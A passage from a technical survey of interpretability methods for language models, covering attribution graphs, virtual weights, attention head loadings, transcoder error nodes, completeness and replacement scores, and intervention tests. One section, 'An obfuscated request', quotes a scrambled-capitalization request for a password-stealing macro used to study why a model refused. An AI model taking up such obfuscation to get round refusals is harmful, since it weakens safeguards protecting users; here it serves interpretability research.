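| G only | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| H only | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.12 | 0.9 | −0.54 |
| G, then H | 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Whole edge | | | 1.98 | | 0.89 |

The direct path contributes the same amount on both prompts, but the edge shrinks by more than half because the heads attend differently.

Attention carries all of an edge between different tokens. A signal that passes through two heads can travel through any token in between. These routes all have the same fixed weight, so their combined contribution depends on the product of the two heads' attention along each route, summed over the routes.

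### Two omissions

Ameisen and colleagues describe two prompts for which their graphs explained very little. One is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from "Sally" features at the earlier token to "say Sally" features and the "Sally" logit at the last token.

Virtual weights miss these edges completely, because the two ends are at different tokens.

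The graph includes the contribution that the virtual weight leaves out, but it doesn't explain why a head attended to "Sally". In small attention-only models, heads do this because "Sally" came after an earlier "Aunt" that matches the current token, a behavior called induction. The "Aunt" features affect the result by changing where the head attends, but the graph has no edge for that effect because it treats attention patterns as given. If the prompt had also mentioned an Uncle Bob, the graph might show a strong edge from "Sally" and a weak one from "Bob" without showing that "Aunt" made the difference.

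The other prompt asks in what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers "B", and the graph traces this to features for the letter B and for tokens that follow "(b)". The graph omits the step where the model works out that 1945 is correct. Ameisen and colleagues found three "correct answer" features that fire on the right option, and showed through interventions that these features play a crucial role. The researchers suspected that the features guide attention.

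Only the first omission creates a mismatch between virtual weights and attributions. Even if a researcher could predict every edge in the multiple-choice graph from fixed weights, they still couldn't explain why the model chose B, because the heads that copy "B" to the output could presumably also copy "A" or "C".

### Crediting an edge to particular heads

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended attribution graphs to address which heads carry an edge and why those heads attend where they do.

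Transcoders alone, whether per-layer or cross-layer, make it hard to work out which heads carry an edge, because there are so many paths between distant features. Kamath and colleagues therefore placed features between the attention layers, so that no edge could pass through more than one head in a row. They considered three ways to do this:

- replace attention layers with multi-token transcoders, whose features move between tokens using a weighted combination of the original heads' attention patterns;
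- train sparse autoencoders on the output of each attention layer and add their features to the graph;
- train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between adjacent layers.

They used the third. Each edge is then the sum of a part that stays in the residual stream, a part that passes through the MLP and a part that passes through attention. They call each head's contribution to the attention part its head loading:

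$$a_s\,a_t\,\alpha_h\,(v_t^{\top} O_h V_h\, v_s)$$

Here $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the decoder vectors of the two autoencoder features, and $O_hV_h$ is the head's output-value matrix. The factor in parentheses is again fixed, while the activations and the attention $\alpha_h$ depend on the prompt.

The method separates the heads, but its edges through the MLPs are not linear, unlike those through transcoders, so they may hold only for the prompt in question. It therefore loses the fixed connections across MLPs that make virtual weights useful.

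Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, kept the cross-layer transcoder and measured each head's role without listing the paths. To score a head, they recalculated an edge without any of the paths through that head and took the difference. In the example above, head G would score 1.10 on the first prompt (0.80 + 0.30) and head H would score 0.18 (−0.12 + 0.30). These scores add up to 1.28, but attention contributes only 0.98, because the path through both heads is counted twice. The scores can therefore show which heads matter, but they don't divide the edge into separate parts.

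The calculation took several hours for each graph of GPT-2 small. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", more than 40 of the model's 144 heads were needed to account for 80% of the attribution from the "large" features to the output "small". After Draye and colleagues trained the model to use sparse attention, five heads were enough.

Kamath and colleagues studied a similar prompt in French on Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that a limited set of heads carried the edges from "small" to "large". This doesn't necessarily conflict with the GPT-2 result, because the Haiku edges span only one layer, so only the heads in that layer can contribute.

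### Measured and unmeasured shares

Attention carries 100% of an edge between different tokens, by construction. Within one token, its share could be anything, and neither Kamath and colleagues nor Draye and colleagues report it for individual edges or as an average over a graph. Counting the heads behind an edge doesn't show this share. Kamath and colleagues report intervening on roughly 3–10% of heads in the "Aunt Sally" experiment, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the edges those heads carry. The newline feature in the one-layer model, where input through attention almost cancels the direct input from token positions, is a measured case, but it involves a single feature in a very small model.

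The split within one token would be easy to calculate in an ordinary transcoder graph, by subtracting the direct part from each edge.

A researcher could also get a lower bound from existing graphs by adding up the absolute sizes of the edges between different tokens and dividing by the total for all edges. The result would be most informative for unpruned graphs, since pruning may remove more of one kind of edge than the other.

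### Why a head attends where it does

A head's attention score for a pair of tokens depends on the residual stream at both. The token that receives the information is on the query side, and the token that the head attends to is on the key side. Kamath and colleagues write each stream as a sum of features, a constant and an error, and multiply out the product. The part of the score that comes from pairs of features is

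$$\sum_{i,j} a_i\,a_j\,(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\,v_j)$$

where $i$ runs over features on the query side, $j$ runs over features on the key side, and $W_{QK}$ is the head's matrix for comparing the two. If 100 features are active at each token, the sum has 10,000 terms for one head. The researchers list the largest.

This explains the score but not the attention, because a head's attention to one token also depends on its scores for all the others. If two tokens have scores of 3 and 1, the softmax gives the first 88% of the attention. Raising the second score to 3 cuts that to 50%, even though the first token's score hasn't changed. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the scores for the other tokens, but they still have to search them by hand for important effects.

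For "Aunt Sally", the largest terms suggest two steps. Some heads at the first "Sally" attend to the preceding title, "Aunt", and mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt. Heads at the second "Aunt" then attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, the researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the key side of the heads with high loadings. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally".

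They needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads. They think later heads otherwise start attending to "Sally" to compensate.

On the multiple-choice prompt, the heads that carry "B" tend to attend to tokens with "correct answer" features, especially when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers tested this by suppressing those features on option B and adding them to another option. They could not fully trace where the "correct answer" features come from, because error nodes hide their inputs from other tokens.

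A third example shows how attention can change an attribution even when the source features are largely the same. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Features at "banana" provide strong input to a later feature for plausible properties in the yellow case, and to one for statements that don't fit in the red case. Different heads carry the signal in the two cases, and which heads attend depends on whether the color matches the banana. Changing the color features on the query side of these heads was enough to switch the answer from "Yes" to "No".

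A list of fixed weights for each head could include both connections from "banana". To know which one the model uses, a researcher would also need to know the color and how it affects attention.

### Variation across prompts

Golimblevskaia and colleagues use attention to describe features that they can't describe from virtual weights. Their method, CircuitLens, measures how much each earlier token contributes to a feature through each head:

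$$\alpha_h\,\big(W_{OV}^{\top}e_t\cdot r\big)$$

where $r$ is the whole residual stream at the earlier token. This gives credit to a token rather than to a particular feature at that token. CircuitLens keeps the unusually large contributions and hides the rest of the text.

Feature 619 in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B (L12F619) shows why it helps to look at contributions through attention. WeightLens, which uses only the weights, does worst in layer 12. The words that activate L12F619 have no clear pattern, but the tokens that contribute through attention show that the feature responds to things the text has already mentioned or marks with words such as "the", "this", "former" or "latter". A list of tokens with large virtual weights would not reveal this, because the feature depends on how a word relates to the earlier text.

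CircuitLens also groups the texts that activate a feature by which earlier features and heads contribute most. First-layer features average 1.05 groups each, compared with 4.5 in layer 7, 2.8 in layer 12 and 2.95 in layer 21. If a feature has several groups with different main contributors, no single ranking of its inputs can be right for all of them. The exact numbers are less reliable because they depend on the clustering settings. CircuitLens also treats the same head attending to different distances as different contributors, which could split texts that use the same features.

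In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) studied variation on a standard task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", the model should answer "Mary". The researchers used 15 wordings and put the correct name first in half the prompts and second in the other half.

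The method starts with the components that directly affect the answer. When one of these is an attention head, it finds the signals from earlier components that made the head attend to a particular token. To find them, it removes the most important signals until the attention falls below a threshold, then repeats the process for the earlier heads. The signals are directions in the residual stream taken from each head's $W_{QK}$, not transcoder features.

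In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear clusters, one for each order of the names, and the wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed smaller, more numerous clusters that matched the wording. A circuit from one prompt may therefore be a good guide to only some other prompts, and the aspects of a prompt that matter differ between models.

One GPT-2 head in layer 9 helps produce the answer with both name orders but receives very different signals in each. When the correct name comes second, four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and the layer 9 head responds to that mark. When the correct name comes first, the head relies on more general cues about parallel structure. An AI model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and about 63% of the GPT-2 signals had a description that fit better than chance.

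This variation is in why heads attend where they do, so it doesn't necessarily make attributions harder to predict. If the layer 9 head attends to the correct name in both cases and copies it in the same way, the edges it carries could be similar even though it attends for different reasons. Franco and colleagues did not compare edges between transcoder features.

### Whether fixed weights for each head would be enough

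Fixed weights for each head covered every path in the one-layer model, but deeper models also have paths through several heads in turn. In GPT-2 small, a signal from a first-layer feature to the output crosses 11 attention layers with 12 heads each. There are 132 paths through exactly one head, 7,920 through two and 285,120 through three, and each path has its own fixed weight for every pair of source and target. The number of paths matters less if the longer ones contribute little, but the head counts from GPT-2 don't show whether they do, because they don't separate short paths from long ones.

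Individual heads may also be the wrong units for describing connections through attention. In preliminary work reported in *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained multi-token transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Transcoders limited to one head per feature usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. This suggests that the model often spreads one meaningful connection across several heads. If so, the fixed weight for any one head describes only part of that connection.

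The spreading also seems to extend across layers. A sparse autoencoder trained jointly on heads from layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same overall error.

Each feature in a multi-token transcoder uses the heads in fixed proportions, so a researcher could combine the weights of several heads into one. But Jermyn and colleagues note that features learned from attention outputs have no fixed proportions, and the heads that contribute to them vary from prompt to prompt.

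Another option is to replace the attention layers with simpler units. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse replacement heads that each read a single direction at one token and write a single direction at another. If the graph includes these heads as nodes, a path through several attention layers becomes a series of steps, each with a fixed weight. Neuronpedia offers such graphs for the open model Qwen3-1.7B, and its *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* credits the graphs to the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. For each attention node, the site lists the query and key features that contribute most to where the node attends.

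This deals with the large number of paths, but the prompt still determines how much each head attends to each token. Fixed weights can help explain this too, because each head has a fixed weight for every pair of query and key features. Kamath and colleagues found that these weights tend to be positive in heads that respond when a statement fits and negative in heads that respond when it doesn't, so the weights partly indicate what a head detects. But because of the softmax, the attention a token receives also depends on the scores of the other tokens in the context, and in models with rotary position embedding the weights change with the distance between tokens. Even a complete set of fixed weights would therefore not show which paths the model uses on a particular prompt.

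Adding units for attention can also make the graph less complete. When Kamath and colleagues tried multi-token transcoders and autoencoders on attention outputs, reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions.

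## How much comes from what the transcoder misses

Targets also receive input from error nodes, which have no virtual weights. The share of input from error nodes depends on the transcoder, the model and the prompt.

### Why an error node has outputs but no inputs

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, the paper on the software tool of that name, define an error node as the MLP's true output $y$ minus the transcoder's reconstruction $\hat{y}$:

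$$\varepsilon = y - \hat{y}$$

The 18-layer model has MLPs in 17 of its layers, so a 20-token prompt produces 340 error nodes. With the largest CLT, it also activates about 1,760 features.

The outgoing edges are easy to calculate. The error is a vector in the residual stream, just like the output of a feature, so it contributes $\varepsilon \cdot e_t$ to a later target at the same token, plus whatever attention heads carry. (As before, this leaves normalization aside.)

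Error nodes have no incoming edges, which would have to divide the error among the earlier features that caused it. A feature's preactivation can be divided this way because it is a linear function of the residual stream. The error is the difference between the outputs of two nonlinear functions, so it can't be divided the same way, and the calculation treats it as a constant. Earlier features do affect the error, but the graph doesn't record how, so a trace that reaches an error node ends there.

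An error node has no fixed weight to a target because its direction, unlike a decoder vector's, changes with every prompt. For a target with the encoder vector (1, 5, −1), an error of (0.2, 0.2, −0.1) adds 1.3 to the preactivation, while an error of the same length, (0.2, −0.2, 0.1), subtracts 0.9.

Part of the error comes from concepts that the dictionary is too small to include. If one of these is the target's strongest input, the virtual weights could rank every active feature correctly and still miss it.

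### Completeness and replacement

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on errors. Both start from the absolute values of the inputs to each node, rescaled as before to sum to one. Multiplying these shares along a path gives the path's strength. A node's influence is the total strength of all paths from it to the output.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, write out both scores for a graph with a single output logit. Let $f_v$ be the share of node $v$'s input that comes from features and token embeddings, and let $w_v$ be the node's influence, with the logit itself at $w = 1$. The completeness score is a weighted average over the features and the logit:

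$$C = \frac{\sum_v w_v f_v}{\sum_v w_v}$$

The replacement score $R$ is the total influence of the token embeddings. All influence on the logit starts at either an embedding or an error node, so $R$ is the share that goes from the prompt to the output without passing through an error node.

Suppose a token embedding feeds feature X, X feeds feature Y, and Y feeds the logit. X, Y and the logit each get 80% of their input from the node before them and 20% from an error node. Completeness is then 0.80, because all three have the same share of non-error input. But only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51 of the influence on the logit starts at the embedding, so the replacement score is 0.51.

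The two definitions imply an exact relation:

$$1 - R = W\,(1 - C), \qquad W = \sum_v w_v$$

$W$ is the average number of edges in a random walk backward from the logit to an embedding or an error node, where each step goes to an input with probability equal to that input's share. In the example, $W$ is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 2.44, and 2.44 × 0.2 gives the missing 0.49. Since $W$ is at least one, the replacement score cannot exceed completeness, and the gap between them widens as paths get longer.

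Both scores count an edge in full even if attention carried all of it, so neither measures the direct share. In the earlier worked example with sources P, Q, R and S, errors supplied 0.6 of the 8.0 units of input on prompt A and 1.4 of the 10.0 on prompt B. If none of the attention input started at an error node, the target's $f_v$ would be 93% on A and 86% on B. $f_v$ would then be higher on A, even though the direct share was lower there, at 55% compared with 76% on B. A graph with edges only between different tokens could get 1.0 on both scores with a direct share of zero.

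Completeness suggests that a target's $f_v$ is a rough upper limit on its direct share. The share can be larger only if attention cancels part of the direct contribution from the same source.

### Scores for the 18-layer model

Ameisen and colleagues evaluated their graphs on 260 short passages of ordinary text, chosen so that the next token was not trivial to predict. Switching from per-layer transcoders to CLTs improved the average scores more than any other change to the method. Adding features also helped a lot, but with diminishing returns.

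They give exact figures for one prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". The values in the last column come from the relation above.

| Transcoder (10 million features) | Completeness | Replacement | Implied average path, in edges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 | 1.9 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 2.9 |

These scores accompany pruned graphs of a single prompt, so they illustrate the difference but aren't averages for the model. The two graphs have almost the same error per node. Most of the gap in replacement score comes from path length. With paths as short as the CLT's, the per-layer graph would have scored about 0.57. A CLT can shorten paths by skipping steps that the original model takes, so its higher replacement score doesn't prove that it describes the computation more accurately.

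The largest CLT for this model has a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a CLT with 30 million features has an error of 21.7%, even though it uses more active features per token (235 compared with 88). If these percentages refer to squared length, as is usual, a typical error vector would be about a third as long as the output it belongs to (√0.115 ≈ 0.34), and nearly half as long for Haiku. The effect on a particular target also depends on the error's direction, because an error perpendicular to the target's encoder vector contributes nothing directly.

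Ameisen and colleagues also replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model with the largest CLT, without correcting for errors, and compared the most likely next token with the original model's. The two matched on 50% of prompts. The test left out the easiest predictions, where the original model was more than 80% confident, and let errors build up from layer to layer.

### Dictionary size and reconstruction error

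Zhuo and colleagues trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers, and increased the dictionary from 8,192 to 32,768 features per layer while keeping 360 features active per token. The share of variance left unexplained was proportional to the dictionary size raised to the power −0.16, so each doubling reduced it by about 11%. If the trend continued, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many features. Doubling the number of active features instead of the dictionary size reduced it by about 9%.

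The errors are also spread unevenly across layers. With 10 active features in every layer, the unexplained variance was about 5–12% in the first few layers and more than 40% in layers 15 to 19. Zhuo and colleagues then let the CLT distribute its 360 active features freely across layers. It used more in the middle layers and fewer in the last ones, but this lowered the error in layers 15 to 19 by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Targets that read the stream soon after these layers may get much more of their input from errors than the average over the whole model suggests.

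A larger dictionary converts some of the error into features, which have virtual weights, so fixed weights could account for more of a target's input. But the new features also add accidental overlaps, and in the 18-layer model the larger dictionaries did not make the graphs better at predicting the effects of interventions.

Lower reconstruction error usually goes with a higher replacement score, but not always. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, 2025) presents tests by several research groups on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. One variant gives each per-layer transcoder a skip connection, which is a linear map from the MLP's input to its output. This reduced the reconstruction error but generally did not improve the replacement score. The linear map also passes on errors from earlier layers, and that part of its output does not raise the replacement score.

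Training the transcoders to preserve the model's predictions didn't help either. For one set of GPT-2 transcoders with skip connections, this training lowered the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the version with transcoders from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

A transcoder can also reconstruct things that barely affect the output. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* kept only the most active neurons in each MLP of Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear map to correct the result. This left much more variance unexplained than transcoders did, but kept the model's predictions closer to the original's. So the percentage of variance a transcoder misses is only a proxy for how much of the relevant computation it misses.

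### Open transcoders

Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, a software library for training CLTs, report approximate scores for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The table puts them next to other published scores for open models:

| Source | Model and transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draye and colleagues | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, CLTs | about 0.95 | about 0.8 |
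| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base, four types of CLT, 100 prompts | 0.889–0.902 | 0.577–0.617 |
| Lindsey and colleagues | GPT-2, per-layer with skip connections | not given | 0.723 |
| *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* | Gemma 3 1B, per-layer | not given | 0.62 (median) |

Qwen's best replacement score, 0.617, is almost the same as the CLT's 0.61 in the "telephone" example, but Qwen's completeness is higher, at 0.90 compared with 0.80. The relation between the scores implies that an average path in the Qwen graphs has about 3.9 edges, twice as many as in the example, so each node in the Qwen graphs gets less of its input from errors. Completeness is the more relevant score for comparing virtual weights with the inputs to one target, because longer paths don't lower it.

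The scores also depend on how many features are active. Among the four types of CLT that Zhuo and colleagues compared, the one with the most unexplained variance (32%, versus 27% for the best) had the second-highest replacement score. They attribute this to its having 452 active features per token, compared with at most 360 for the others. A graph built from all of a model's MLP neurons would have a replacement score of 1.0, since it leaves nothing out, but it would be far too dense to read.

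Prompt length may matter as well, and most of the transcoder scores come from short prompts. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) calculated both scores for 300 conversations of two, four or six turns, using sparse autoencoder features instead of transcoders. Both scores were higher for longer conversations, for reasons that are still unclear.

Pruning lowers the scores because the calculation counts removed nodes as errors. For another acronym prompt in the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. A pruned graph's low score may therefore be due more to the removed nodes than to what the transcoder missed.

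*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) explains that Neuronpedia's "completeness" and "replacement" scores for a subgraph count only the features that someone has put into groups. They aren't comparable with the scores of the same names for a whole graph.

### An obfuscated request

A transcoder's average scores on ordinary text poorly predict its performance on prompts that differ from its training data. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the model refuses a user's scrambled request for malware: "Write an office macro TAhT SEaRChEs fOS AND EtEIaFTxLRS pASWORdS".

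The graph shows refusal-related features at the tokens that open the assistant's reply. It doesn't show what in the request activated them, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens are error nodes, and the trace stops there.

At least two explanations fit what remains. The model may have unscrambled enough of the words to recognize a request to steal passwords. Or it may have reacted to the strange capitalization, which could resemble other attempts to get around its safeguards. The graph doesn't show which explanation is right, because the error nodes contain whatever the model computed from those tokens.

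Completeness can look acceptable even when most of the output's input traces back to errors. Suppose the refusal output gets 95% of its input from a single refusal feature, and that feature gets 90% of its input from errors and 10% from token embeddings. Completeness would be 0.54 because the last step is well explained, but the replacement score would be only 0.095.

A researcher could still get some hypotheses by using virtual weights to list the refusal features' usual inputs. But if those inputs aren't active on the scrambled tokens, the list can't show what took their place.

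## Intervention tests, layer distance and dictionary size

An attribution graph describes a version of the model in which transcoder features and error nodes replace the MLPs. Its arithmetic is exact for its own prompt, but the original model could compute the same values differently. Researchers check for this by changing a feature's activation and recording the downstream effects. These experiments also provide most of the evidence about layer distance and dictionary size, although they don't compare virtual weights with attributions.

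### Switching features off

The Spearman correlation of 0.72 mentioned earlier comes from an experiment on 20 prompts. Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in a prompt's graph, one at a time, and recorded how much the activation of each later feature changed in the original model, relative to its starting value. They compared the size of this change with the first feature's influence on the later one, meaning the total strength of all the paths between them in the graph. Few pairs of features had a large influence but no effect, or a small influence but a large effect.

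The intervention tests switched a feature off by removing its contribution from the MLP outputs of three layers, starting with the feature's own, and then holding those outputs fixed. They also kept the attention patterns from the unmodified run. The choice of three layers was arbitrary. Because influence has no sign, the comparison doesn't check whether a source raised or lowered the target as the graph predicts.

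Influence and the effect of an intervention both depend on the prompt, so the correlation doesn't measure how well virtual weights predict attributions. In the earlier worked example, sources P, Q and R contributed 0.9, 1.5 and 2.0 to the target on prompt A, although their virtual weights were 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. Switching off each source would lower the target's preactivation by the amount that source contributed. These reductions would correlate at +1 with the attributions and −1 with the virtual weights.

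Direct connections are almost certain to pass this kind of test. With attention patterns fixed, the source's output reaches the target through the same linear map that the graph uses, so removing the source has nearly the effect that the edge predicts. Ameisen and colleagues note that the match is guaranteed if the intervention extends to the target's own layer. Indirect effects are more informative. If feature A excites B and B excites C, inhibiting A lowers B almost automatically, but C falls only if the original MLPs pass the change on as the transcoder does. The 0.72 correlation combines direct and indirect effects, so it could be lower for indirect effects alone.

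In intervention tests, a feature's influence in the graph best predicted how much the model's output changed when the feature was switched off, followed by its direct edge to the output and then its activation. Multi-step paths therefore matter, and a virtual weight describes at most one link in such a path.

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, extended the method to an image generator that processes text and image tokens in separate streams. They tested their graphs by changing feature activations and judging the effect on the final image. In one test, they tried to stop the model from always giving an object its usual color. Changing features chosen from the attribution graph worked more often than changing the target feature alone, and destroyed the object less often than changing the same number of features chosen by co-activation. This suggests that attributions contain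 information missing from co-activation, but again the attributions came from individual prompts.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* tested individual edges on 300 conversations and found substantial agreement between an edge's weight and the change in the target's preactivation. The test used only the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph, so it couldn't detect strong effects missing from the graph.

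### How errors build up across layers

In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the residual stream at one token and compared how the original model and the version with transcoder features responded. They added a random direction, added a feature's encoder vector, or changed the activation of an earlier feature. Both models used the same fixed attention patterns, and constant error terms made them agree exactly without a disturbance.

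One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means that they point in the same direction, and 0 that their directions are unrelated) and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Two responses of equal magnitude with a cosine similarity of 0.8 would have an error of 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4, so the models may differ mainly in the direction of their responses at this distance.

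The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. The direction of the response became less accurate gradually, but its size could become badly wrong. The researchers suspect normalization is responsible, because the version with transcoder features keeps each normalization divisor at its original value. In the original model, a disturbance that makes the residual stream vector longer also increases the divisor.

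This decay limits how much we can learn about the original model over long distances from either virtual weights or attributions. It doesn't make virtual weights worse at predicting attributions, since both describe the version of the model with transcoder features. The direct edge between two features ten layers apart can be exact even though most of the effect of changing the source feature passes through the MLPs in between.

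These results look worse than those of the case studies, where interventions usually had the expected effects, but the case studies used less demanding tests. The researchers typically changed several related features at once, checked only the direction of the effect, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They also often had to set features to negative multiples of their original activation, because setting them to zero did not change the output enough.

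### Long connections that replace several steps

The norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so information written early makes up a shrinking share of it. To keep that information readable, the model has to write it again at a larger magnitude. A per-layer transcoder represents this amplification with a chain of similar features, while a CLT can use one feature that writes to many layers.

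Paths through a CLT graph are therefore shorter. Ameisen and colleagues give an average length of 2.3 edges from the token embeddings to the output for the CLT with 10 million features, compared with 3.7 for per-layer transcoders with the same total. The seven-step Copenhagen chain described earlier, which the CLT collapsed into layer 1, is an example. (The averages of 1.9 and 2.9 edges worked out earlier were for a different prompt and included paths that end at error nodes.)

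In a simplified example, seven consecutive layers each add 1 to a later target's preactivation. Per-layer transcoders would represent this with seven features, each with an activation of 1 and a virtual weight of 1. A CLT could use a single feature with an activation of 1 and a virtual weight of 7. The CLT's weight is easier to find, but it combines seven sequential steps in the model's computation.

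Suppose that on another prompt the model stops after two steps, so the target receives only 2 units. Only the first two per-layer features would be active, and they would account for the input correctly. If the CLT feature still had an activation of 1, its attribution would be 7, and the error nodes would have to contribute −5. The CLT's virtual weight would match its attribution perfectly on both prompts, and only the large negative input from the error nodes would show that the weight and the attribution misrepresented what the model did on the second.

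The per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt also shows more than amplification. Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. The CLT graph doesn't show this interaction. If the original model works this way, the CLT computes the same answer in a different way.

### The argument that CLTs skip layers

Some researchers argue that CLT training rewards such shortcuts. Training depends on how well the CLT reconstructs the MLP outputs and how few features it uses, and neither measure requires it to take the same steps as the model.

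The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use for each active feature is proportional to

$$\tanh\!\big(c\,a\,\lVert W_{\text{dec}}\rVert\big)$$

where $a$ is the feature's activation, $c$ is a constant, and $\lVert W_{\text{dec}}\rVert$ is the length of all the feature's decoder vectors joined into one. Suppose a model goes from Copenhagen to Denmark in one layer and uses Denmark to write something else in the next. A CLT could represent this with two features, each with one decoder vector. It could also use only a Copenhagen feature that writes both layers' outputs. If every activation and decoder vector has size 1 and $c = 1$, two features cost 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52, while the shortcut costs tanh(√2) = 0.89. The shortcut is cheaper and reconstructs the outputs equally well, provided that Copenhagen always leads to Denmark.

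In a CLT that keeps a fixed number of active features, there is no penalty for extra decoder vectors. Zhuo and colleagues' version selects features by their activation multiplied by the joint length of their decoder vectors, so if two features are otherwise equal, the one that writes to more layers is more likely to be selected.

A CLT's ability to skip intermediate features is limited. If a target depends on the Denmark feature, which "Danish" and "Aarhus" can also activate, a CLT that skips that feature needs a separate connection to the target from each of them. Steps that combine several conditions are harder to skip. In the addition study, a feature could not detect a general sum directly from the two numbers, and the CLT kept the intermediate lookup-table features. The graph for the "DAG" acronym also kept intermediate features, including some that promote words beginning with "DA".

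Zhuo and colleagues provide mixed evidence about where active features are. The CLT that distributes its active features freely averages 10 per layer. Layer 3 gets 13.8, more than its low reconstruction error would suggest, while layer 36, the last, gets only 0.9. They explain that early features can write to all later layers with little extra overhead, so later layers need fewer features of their own. This fits the argument about shortcuts. But most of layers 10 to 22 get 12 to 14 features each, so the CLT still has many active features in the middle of the model. These counts can't show whether it skips particular steps there.

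Researchers from several groups reported a different pattern on Neuronpedia in 2025, in which the number of active features in their transcoders generally increased with depth before dropping sharply in the last few layers. They listed as an open question what a CLT's cross-layer connections correspond to in the original model.

Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs and per-layer transcoders predicted the direction of a disturbance's effects with broadly similar accuracy. The per-layer transcoders had lower normalized error one layer after the disturbance, but their errors built up slightly faster over several layers when the dictionaries were largest. If shortcuts were common and harmful, we might expect CLTs to predict these effects much less accurately than per-layer transcoders. However, the results are averages over many disturbances, so they could hide individual cases in which the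 CLT's account is seriously wrong.

The same concern applies to any transcoder. In a 2025 note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Chris Olah illustrates it with sorting algorithms, which can produce the same result in different ways. He briefly explores a remedy called Jacobian matching. A Jacobian describes how each output changes with each input, so a transcoder trained to match the MLP's Jacobian would have to copy the MLP's sensitivity to input changes as well as its outputs.

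### Feature splitting

A larger dictionary can replace one general feature with several more specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. The features became less general as the CLT grew.

Feature splitting can spread one connection's ERA over many connections. Suppose a "during" feature has a virtual weight of 0.9 to some target, and a larger dictionary replaces it with 12 equally common features for different contexts. If they all keep the original decoder vector, each still has a virtual weight of 0.9 but is active only a twelfth as often, so its ERA is a twelfth of the original's. An unrelated connection with a fifth of the original's ERA would now rank above all 12.

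Agreement on individual prompts also falls. The target's 12 largest virtual weights might come from these 12 features, but only one would be active on a given prompt, so 11 entries in the list would be unused even though the connection is correct.

Sometimes several of the specific features are active together. In the acronym example, three features fire on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. If "Digital" contributes 6 units to a target, split equally among these features, each has an attribution of 2. A different source that contributes 2.5 would rank above each of them, even though "Digital" contributes more than twice as much in total.

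If the target also splits into 12 features, one virtual weight becomes 144. If each source feature shares its context with just one target feature, 12 of these weights would be in use. The other 132 could be equally large but would join features that are never active together. In the co-activation study, they would have looked like interference, although they come from a real connection. Splitting might therefore explain some of the large unused weights in that study, but it is a poor explanation for the game-name feature's connections to peptides and oil refinement, which have nothing to do with games.

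A related problem is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire on some of the cases it should cover. A feature for US cities might stop firing on New York and Los Angeles because those cities have their own features. The general feature's virtual weights would then fail to predict what happens on prompts about those two cities, even though a reader would expect them to apply.

Larger dictionaries improved completeness but not predictions in the disturbance tests. Dictionaries of all sizes predicted the direction of the response about equally well, with signs of a slight decline in the largest. Errors in the predicted magnitude increased as the dictionaries grew.

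### Grouping related features

Ameisen and colleagues deal with splitting by combining related features into groups, which they call supernodes. The contribution of a group to a target through direct paths is the sum of its members' contributions:

$$\sum_{i} a_i V_{it}$$

If all the features in a group have roughly the same virtual weight $V$, their combined attribution is close to $V$ times their total activation, whichever of them are active. Grouping the 12 "during" features would therefore replace 12 connections that each apply on only some prompts with one that applies on every prompt.

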